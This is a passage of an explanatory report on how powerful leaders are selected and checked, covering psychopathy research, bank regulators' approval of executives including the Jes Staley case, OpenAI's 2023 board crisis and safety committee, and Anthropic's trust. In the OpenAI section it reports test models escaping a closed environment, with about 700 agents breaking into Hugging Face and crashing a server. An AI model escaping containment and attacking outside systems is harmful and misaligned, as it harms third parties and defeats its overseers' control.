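In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 samples and found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders or to strike others as leaders. Once in charge, they were slightly less effective, and their subordinates were less likely to find them inspiring or considerate. Men with these tendencies, however, were rated slightly more effective, while women with them were rated less effective.

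If the correlation between psychopathy scores and becoming a leader were 0.1, and half of a group became leaders, 55% of the people with above-average scores would become leaders, compared with 45% of the rest. An effect this small could not be used to predict an individual's career.

A weak tendency can still matter when very few people reach the top. If the same correlation held all the way up and a company promoted 1 person in 1,000, people with psychopathy scores in the top 2.3% of the population would make up nearly 5% of those promoted. Researchers don't know whether the correlation holds that far up, because few chief executives of large companies have taken such a test for a study.

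The popular claim that about 4% of chief executives are psychopaths rests on weak evidence. It goes back to a 2010 study by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, who assessed 203 managers and executives whom seven companies had picked for development programmes. Eight scored above the usual threshold for psychopathy. Most of the 203 were not chief executives, and the companies were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 8 cases out of 203 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

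The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath came from research publicised in 2016 on 261 supply chain professionals, so it is not reliable evidence about chief executives. Results also depend on the questionnaire and on the score at which researchers count someone as a psychopath, so two studies of similar people can produce very different percentages.

The base-rate problem also applies to screening candidates for psychopathy, so most of the people a board flagged would probably be false positives. Candidates also have a strong incentive to give the answers the board wants. Former subordinates are probably a better source than a questionnaire, because they have seen how the candidate treated people who had no power over promotions.

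### How founders are selected

Founders become chief executive without competing for promotion, so no board compares them with rivals who have run similar businesses. Investors decide whether to back them, and their companies then survive or fail in the market.

Both stages favour boldness. Suppose a bold founder has a 10% chance of multiplying an investment by 50 and otherwise loses everything, while a steady founder has an 80% chance of doubling it and otherwise loses everything. On average, the bold founder returns 5 times the investment and the steady one returns 1.6 times. An investor who backs 30 bold founders has a 96% chance of backing at least one who succeeds. But each bold founder's employees and customers depend on a single company, which has a 90% chance of failing.

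Famous founders are the ones whose bets paid off. If 1,000 bold founders start out and 900 fail, those 900 are soon forgotten, while each of the other 100 can point to a decade of being right when cautious people were wrong. Some of that record is skill, but the founder has little reason to suspect how much of it was luck, and may take the next bet more readily after winning several.

The evidence on founders' traits is thin but fits this account. The 33 founders in Kaplan and Sorensen's data scored extremely high on charisma, which here means being enthusiastic, persuasive and aggressive more than analytical. Charisma helps founders raise money and recruit staff. Adams and colleagues found that in Sweden, founders who ran their companies scored slightly lower (by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations) on the traits measured at 18 than chief executives of companies without a controlling family.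 Founders may make up for this with knowledge of the business or a willingness to try what others would not.

Investors also remove founders, often against the founders' will. Noam Wasserman found in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) that half of the founders of 212 American start-ups were no longer chief executive after three years, and that fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Investors in effect evaluate founders continuously, with money at stake and the votes to act. But they mostly assess whether the founder can manage a larger business, and they have less reason to consider harm to outsiders. Their power also shrinks as the company succeeds, because a founder with many eager investors can demand terms that make removal difficult.

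## Bank executives who need a regulator's approval

The board of a British bank chooses its chief executive, as General Electric's directors did, but the person it picks cannot take up the post until regulators agree. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, shares this power with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave. They can block a candidate they consider unfit, but they don't look for the best one. They can also later fine or ban someone they approved.

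The regulators' powers come from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial sector.

### What the regime was meant to fix

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis and the scandal over LIBOR, an interest rate that traders at several banks had manipulated. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and it argued that nobody is accountable unless a specific individual is. At HBOS, a large lender that needed a public rescue, the regulator had by then fined only one executive, the head of corporate lending.

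The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes two further faults in the old system. Bankers with poor records could move to a new firm that knew nothing about them. Regulators had to approve so many appointments that they had too little time for the important ones. Before the change, close to 14,800 people held posts that needed approval for the PRA's purposes. By 2020 there were about 7,850 such posts.

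### Approval, references and personal liability

The chief executive and the heads of finance, risk and operations now need the regulators' approval before they take up the post. Non-executive directors need it too if they chair the board or its audit, risk or pay committee. The bank must first satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound. The regulators then review the documents and interview some candidates.

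The bank must also ask every employer of the past six years for a reference that covers misconduct, and British financial firms must reply. The New Jersey bishops who protected Theodore McCarrick were under no such rule when they left things out. Even under this rule, a former employer may write vaguely, especially if it was glad to see the person go.

Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank's payment system fails for a week, the regulators can look up who answers for technology and ask what that person did to prevent it. They can fine or ban the manager only if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

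Pay rules add to the pressure on senior managers, because banks must hold back part of their bonuses for several years and can cancel that part if something goes wrong.

About 139,000 people below the senior managers do work that could significantly harm a firm or its customers. Their employers must certify every year that they are fit and proper, but no regulator has to approve them.

### No refusals in five years

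The Bank of England (2021) disclosed how many applications the PRA had received since the regime began.

| Period | Applications | Withdrawn | Withdrawals as a share of applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2016 | 1,159 | 104 | 9.0% | 0 |
| 2017 | 1,067 | 77 | 7.2% | 0 |
| 2018 | 1,380 | 120 | 8.7% | 0 |
| 2019 | 1,318 | 103 | 7.8% | 0 |
| 2020 | 1,089 | 67 | 6.2% | 0 |

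The PRA says it never had to refuse anyone. A bank that expects a refusal can withdraw its application before the decision, which spares the candidate a formal rejection. Other withdrawals have ordinary causes, such as a candidate taking another job, and the PRA has not published a breakdown. The regulators may therefore have effectively turned away anywhere from no applicants to about 1 in 13, which would be the figure if every withdrawal was made to avoid a refusal.

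Defenders of the regime add that banks don't propose people who would fail, which is plausible because a public rejection would embarrass both the bank and the candidate. But a regulator would report no refusals whether it deterred every unfit candidate or approved everyone, so it is impossible to tell from the figure which kind of regulator Britain has.

In the year to September 2020, the regulators interviewed about 5% of candidates, or roughly 70 of 1,360. Most approvals therefore rested on documents, much as the US Army's file boards rely on evaluations, although bank supervisors may already know a candidate from earlier dealings. Documents are good at revealing a recorded offence or a missing qualification, but they are unlikely to show that an executive beat rivals to promotion by taking risks that happened to pay off.

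The regulators could also approve a candidate they had doubts about for a limited period or on conditions. They had given only 24 time-limited approvals by the end of 2020, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*.

Checks after appointment also produced few cases. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA 16 times that they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. That is about one case a year for every 2,200 posts, whereas commanders in the US nuclear forces removed 2.9% of their people in 1990. We would expect a lower rate among bank executives, who are older and have been through more selection, but the PRA itself called the number modest.

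Firms may be avoiding the formal label. Between 2014 and 2018 they reported nearly 400 serious incidents for which they had cut someone's bonus. Many of these involved people below senior manager level, and some happened before the regime began, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Still, a bank that cuts a bonus without using the label can punish someone without creating a disciplinary record that would follow them to their next job.

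The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its evaluation in late 2020. The cases it had brought by then mainly concerned conduct under the older rules.

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said that the regime had improved behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, and the PRA advised some caution about the result. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey reached fewer than 10% of the firms covered by the regime. A survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more useful because it asked people who work under the leaders. The share who agreed that senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the mix of banks surveyed changed over the period, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without the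 regime.

### Jes Staley at Barclays

Jes Staley, who had spent more than 30 years at JPMorgan, became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. The regulators approved him under the old system, and his approval carried over when the new one began three months later.

In June 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a recently hired senior employee and the part that Jes Staley, the bank's chief executive, had played in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written them, but they failed. Trying to unmask a whistleblower is serious because employees who fear exposure stop reporting. In 2018 the UK's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, fined him £642,430. They found that he had acted without due care, which was especially important because the letters concerned him personally. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

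That decision was in effect a second test of his fitness, and the regulators had better evidence than the first time because they had seen how he used his power when someone criticised him. A single lapse of judgement may not justify ending a career, but this one was about as clear a warning as regulators are likely to get.

The next case concerned Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. US authorities arrested Epstein again in July 2019, and he died in jail the next month. The FCA asked Barclays about the relationship. In an October 2019 reply that Staley had approved, Barclays claimed that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their contact had ended well before Staley joined the bank.

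Hundreds of emails contradicted both statements, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. He had been in touch with Epstein in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015, and indirectly in 2016 and 2017. The FCA's case was about the letter's accuracy, not Epstein's crimes.

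Staley challenged the FCA's decision to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. On 26 June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears such challenges, ruled against him. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) reports that the tribunal found he had known the letter was inaccurate when he approved it and had recklessly misled the FCA. He had broken the rules on integrity, on openness with regulators and on disclosing what they would expect to know. The tribunal also found that he had a clear motive to play down the friendship and that, when he described it to Barclays, he had no reason to expect the emails to emerge. It reduced the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld shares he might otherwise have received.

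When regulators approved Staley in 2015, they missed a friendship that was still active that month. They might have missed it under today's rules too. A six-year reference would have covered Staley's last years at JPMorgan, but references cover misconduct at work, and a friendship with a convicted man is not in itself a breach. The regulators could have asked Staley directly, but he might have given the same false account he gave four years later.

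The FCA eventually succeeded because it checked his answer against documents, whereas John Paul II had taken McCarrick's denial on trust. The duty to be open with regulators also helped, because a tribunal can compare a letter with emails much more easily than it can decide which friendships make a banker unfit.

Accountability was slow, however. Staley left Barclays in November 2021, about two years after the letter. The FCA published its decision in October 2023, and the tribunal ruled almost two years after that. The ban may deter other executives from misleading the FCA, but it came more than three and a half years after he left, too late to protect Barclays from anything he might have done as chief executive.

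Withholding pay is quicker, because a bank can freeze a bonus while an investigation continues. But in October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum period for holding back bonuses to four years, from seven for certain senior posts (PRA, 2026). If misconduct stays hidden longer than that, the bank may have to recover money it has already paid, which is much harder than withholding it.

### Licensing brokers in the United States

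The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator and a model for some proposals on AI, registers more than 600,000 individuals. Applicants submit fingerprints, disclose criminal charges and financial troubles, and pass an examination for their kind of work. Supervisors take further examinations. The law disqualifies anyone with a felony conviction in the past ten years, certain lesser convictions or a ban by another regulator, though a firm may ask FINRA for an exception. Fixed grounds leave less room for prejudice than a judgement about character, but they exclude only people whom some authority has already caught. FINRA also publishes brokers' records, but firms still hire people with bad ones. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these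 advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

### Objections and the reforms of 2026

British firms have complained loudly about delay. In 2023 the regulators had a large backlog, which left banks and their chosen executives unsure of start dates. This complaint is now mostly out of date. The FCA (2026) reported that it was deciding 99.7% of applications within the legal limit of three months and 94.7% within two. The PRA decided 98% within two months.

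The charge of box-ticking mainly concerns the yearly certificates. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms said the certificate had become a formality, and that large firms described thousands of assessments that added little. A minority said that certification makes staff below the top feel accountable. A bank that earns a great deal from a trader also has a reason to find the trader fit, and more diligence would not remove that conflict of interest.

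It is harder to tell whether the regime deters good candidates. Before it began, critics feared that outsiders would avoid posts that carried personal liability. Some also warned that banks would propose people who resembled previous holders to make approval easier, a version of the Army's "ducks pick ducks" problem. The PRA denied that its test favours such candidates and reported that early nervousness had faded. Nobody appears to have counted the people who declined to apply. The PRA heard that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference. Former employers may also hesitate to write such a comment if it could end someone's career.

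The written statements of responsibility have attracted much less hostility. Banks told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between executives and clarified boards' duties, benefits that do not depend on regulators refusing anyone.

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed to abolish yearly certification and to stop approving some senior managers in advance. Firms would vet these people themselves and notify the regulators. The FCA expects savings of £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), but acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer means of preventing harm. Final rules are due in the first half of 2027, and the changes depend on a bill before Parliament. In November, Ireland's central bank also announced a plan to cut the number of posts it vets in advance by 60%,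 according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026).

Britain would still require approval for core executives but only notification for non-executive posts, according to Norman (2026) in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*. This fits the view that regulators should concentrate on the people who run the bank. But non-executive directors are supposed to challenge the chief executive, and a chief executive who influences their selection may prefer candidates who are less likely to do so. Some respondents to the Treasury warned that, without outside approval, pressure from inside a firm could lead to unsuitable appointments.

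If the change goes ahead, researchers could compare misconduct in the affected posts before and after it. That would be better evidence of what approval achieves than counting refusals. Because so few cases are recorded each year, they might need a decade or more to see a difference.

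## OpenAI: a chief executive removed and restored

No outside body had to approve Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, whereas British regulators must approve the head of a bank. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its founders decided among themselves who would run it. Elon Musk, who supplied most of the early money, and Altman both wanted the job, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

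Altman later testified that Musk had demanded total control of a planned for-profit arm, and at first 90% of its shares. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* also reports Altman's recollection that when Musk was asked what would happen to that control after his death, he suggested it might pass to his children. The other founders refused his demands. Musk left in 2018, and Altman became chief executive the next year.

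OpenAI's other founders had worked with both Musk and Altman, so they had better evidence about them than a background file would have provided. But their debate was about how much power one person should have, and they rejected Musk because he wanted too much. No public account mentions references, a background check or an outside assessment of Altman's character.

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors usually choose new directors. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in November 2018. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was "cautiously optimistic" at first, because the structure seemed able to resist pressure from investors. The structure worked only if the executives kept the board informed.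 Any checks the directors themselves went through are not public.

### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2023 he confided in Toner and wrote the board a memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another.

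On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. McCauley testified that the directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup."

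Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend, and late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. About 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

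The directors gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Of the four who had voted to dismiss him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

### Why the power to dismiss failed

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody overruled them when they did. But the dismissal applied only to OpenAI, and almost everything that made the company valuable could leave with him. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have led the same people in the same work, outside the nonprofit's authority. By contrast, when the Financial Conduct Authority bans a banker, the ban covers senior posts throughout British finance.

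Employees also risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had jobs ready for them, and they stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed. One employee, Josh Achiam, testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. Nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left, and the directors would have had to risk the company to find out. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year and supplied much of the computing power, had no reason to help the directors.

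The board made things worse by explaining so little. Wiblin and Labenz (2023) pointed out in *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI* that by December 2023 the directors had still not explained their reservations in any detail. Perhaps the directors wanted to protect executives who had confided in them. But the staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without specifics. When Sutskever changed sides, the board also lost the colleague who had brought it the complaint.

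The revolt was weak evidence about Altman's honesty, though it could be seen as an overwhelming vote of confidence from the people who worked for him. Most of them had not seen the memo, they were reacting to the same few reports, and they had money at stake. The revolt was strong evidence about who held power. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, concluded that the research staff had enormous influence over the company's direction.

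Labenz's experience suggests that the directors were also poorly informed. After seeing GPT-4 help plan a terrorist attack, and then a "safety" version that was hardly better, Labenz went to a board member and urged the directors to try the model themselves. OpenAI's safety work later turned out to be larger and more successful than Labenz had been able to see, but a director was still getting important information from an outside tester.

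### The evidence about Altman's candour

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and reported in 2024. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the decision. OpenAI's summary of the review added that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

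This finding counts against the popular story that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous model, but it doesn't refute the board's actual charge, which was about candour. Trust and safety are also more closely connected than the finding suggests, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether the safety tests were adequate.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They described memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei now run rival companies, which gives them a motive to think badly of Altman, but they recorded these complaints before they had companies of their own.

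Several of the same people testified the next month, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused the defendants of betraying the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves, and wanted the court to remove Altman. Toner said the board had acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubs that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty.

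Murati gave the most specific testimony. She said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board's pre-release review. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

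That is better evidence than a general complaint about character, because it concerns one statement that another named person could confirm or deny. Still, Altman may have misunderstood what the lawyers had told him, and Murati runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. They asked David Schizer, a governance expert, to assume this was true, and he said that no board should tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion therefore does not help to establish whether the allegation is true.

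Altman denied the charge of dishonesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. He said he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman conceded that there had surely been times in his life when he had not (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)).

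Some evidence supports Altman. Labenz knew what GPT-4 could do months before the public did, compared Altman's public remarks with that knowledge, and found them accurate. Zico Kolter, a director since August 2024, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. Neither man was in a position to know what Altman privately told the board or Murati in 2023.

The accusers' accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and his memo to the whole board. But at least four people who had worked closely with Altman described the same fault, and three of them were directors whose job was to judge him. The bishops who vouched for Theodore McCarrick hid what they knew from the people deciding on his promotion. OpenAI's directors did receive the warning, and they removed Altman, but they could not prevent his return.

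On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims failed on the time limit, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman had lied to anyone. Jes Staley, the Barclays chief executive, had to defend his honesty before a tribunal that compared his account with his emails, but no public body has examined Altman's dealings with his board in that way.

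### Who can stop a release

Altman still has the power to approve a model's release, and two other bodies have a part in the decision.

| Who | Who chooses them | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | Recommends safeguards |
| Chief executive or a designee | The company's board | Decides, and accepts the remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Can demand safeguards or halt the release |

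OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year with four members, including Altman. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led safety research, had resigned earlier that month. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". In September Altman left the committee, and Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (The Decoder).

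In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to the change, and used that power to obtain commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety matters, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

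Most of these powers already existed. Months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. But OpenAI must now give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so it cannot weaken that authority secretly.

The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The difference between a right to approve and a power to halt could matter a great deal when the committee is busy or badly informed. A release that needs the committee's consent would wait until the committee acted, whereas a release it could only halt would go ahead unless someone noticed a problem in time. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out this right, so outsiders cannot tell how far it extends.

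OpenAI's written safety rules are also changing. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and Europe. Breaking it can lead to penalties under California law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, complains that it is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models released to the public and omits the older document's rule that the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

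### How the committee's members are chosen

The committee belongs to the foundation's board and draws its members from it. Altman, whose decisions the committee reviews, also sits on that board. The foundation's board appoints the company's board, and until September 2026 the two had the same members except for Kolter.

Directors who sit on both boards know the business they oversee, and OpenAI must train them every year in their duty to the mission, but they may still think like directors of the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

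The memorandum deals with part of this problem by keeping the committee's chair off the company's board. Kolter may attend that board's meetings and must be given its safety information, but he cannot vote. The memorandum names him as the first chair, which is the closest this case comes to a regulator approving a candidate, but it gives the attorney general no say in choosing his successor.

It also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit to work on the problem and later evaluated AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says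 that in his government role he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour outsiders can verify.

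OpenAI evidently chose Kolter and Christiano for their expertise. This partly answers a complaint from Rosie Campbell, a former employee, who testified that the directors appointed after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Both men already had ties to the company. Kolter knew its founders well enough to attend the launch party in 2015, and Christiano had worked there. Such expertise is scarce, so a ban on people with ties to the company would exclude many of the best candidates. But nobody has published how OpenAI searched, whom else it considered or whether anyone outside the company checked the candidates' independence.

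If the other three members from 2025 still serve, two of the committee's five members now sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. If the committee decides by majority, those two would need the vote of at least one member who is also a company director.

### Delays, and an incident before release

In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a model, citing confidentiality (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Six months later, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

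So the committee does use its power, at least to postpone releases. Postponement may be a more practical check than dismissal, because few employees would resign over a two-week delay. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what danger, and knows of no case where it stopped a release that Altman was determined to make. If he ever defied or misled the committee, the directors' last resort would again be to dismiss him.

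OpenAI itself decided on the best-known delay, that of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The committee's role is not public.

The committee's role in a more serious case is also unknown. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. About 700 agents, or copies of models working on their own, took part. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own reports, says that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the tests resumed three days later. OpenAI did not realise its models were behind the attack until Hugging Face had announced it.

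Power over releases could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. But the committee's remit also includes how OpenAI develops models, so it could have intervened if someone had told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. By Kolter's count, about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in May 2026, but they work for the company. The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo had already observed in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) that the board relied for information on groups whose members the chief executive appointed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded one of these groups, the preparedness team, which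 assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and said they had shared information with outsiders only as their jobs required. One of them had opened an executive's confidential email, by accident according to the letter, and reported it within minutes. This is their account, and a company may have good reason to dismiss people who breach confidentiality. But if employees think they could be dismissed for raising concerns, the committee may never hear of a danger it has the power to stop.

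## Anthropic's trustees and the founders who control AI companies

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's nonprofit. It has five seats for people who own no part of the company, and the trustees appoint most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's seven founders control a bare majority of the votes on nearly all other shareholder matters. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its initial public offering, so both arrangements now apply to a listed company.

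### What the trustees can do

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law does not adequately account for people who bear the consequences of AI without doing business with its makers. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and customers can negotiate terms, but the general public can do none of these things. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but this does not make them answerable to the public.

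The trust holds one special share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the four appointments needs additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three seats on their own. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, but their main power is electing and removing directors.

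Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. It wanted people of "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Since then the serving trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust.

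Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Morley and colleagues present this as a way for the trustees to re-evaluate one another often. But it also means that a trustee who annoys the others by dissenting could be gone within a year. The director of the US Navy's reactor programme has more protection when making unpopular decisions, because that term lasts eight years.

The trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though it may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. This right puts the trustees in a better position than OpenAI's directors in 2023, one of whom learned about GPT-4's dangers from an outside tester. But trustees have to know enough to ask the right questions, so their backgrounds matter.

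### From AI safety to public life

Only one of the original trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, still serves.

| Trustee | Background | Served |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of a global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023–2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023–2026 |
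| Zach Robinson | Head of an effective altruism organisation | 2023–2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge | January–August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

The fifth seat is vacant. Effective altruism, the movement Robinson worked for, tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The newer trustees are better known to the public and have run or advised larger institutions. None of them has made a career in AI safety, though Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, still lists AI safety first among the trust's fields of expertise. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files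 Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

That may be a reasonable choice. The trustees' main task is to pick directors, and Bernanke has more experience of supervising powerful institutions than most AI researchers. A prominent person with an established career elsewhere may also find it easier to resist the company. But if a chief executive assured the trustees that a model's safeguards were adequate, a former central banker would have to rely on other people to check. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, could have judged for himself.

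Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes for a job there still has a financial reason to please its executives. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, who had spent decades in law and government.

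### Three directors against three

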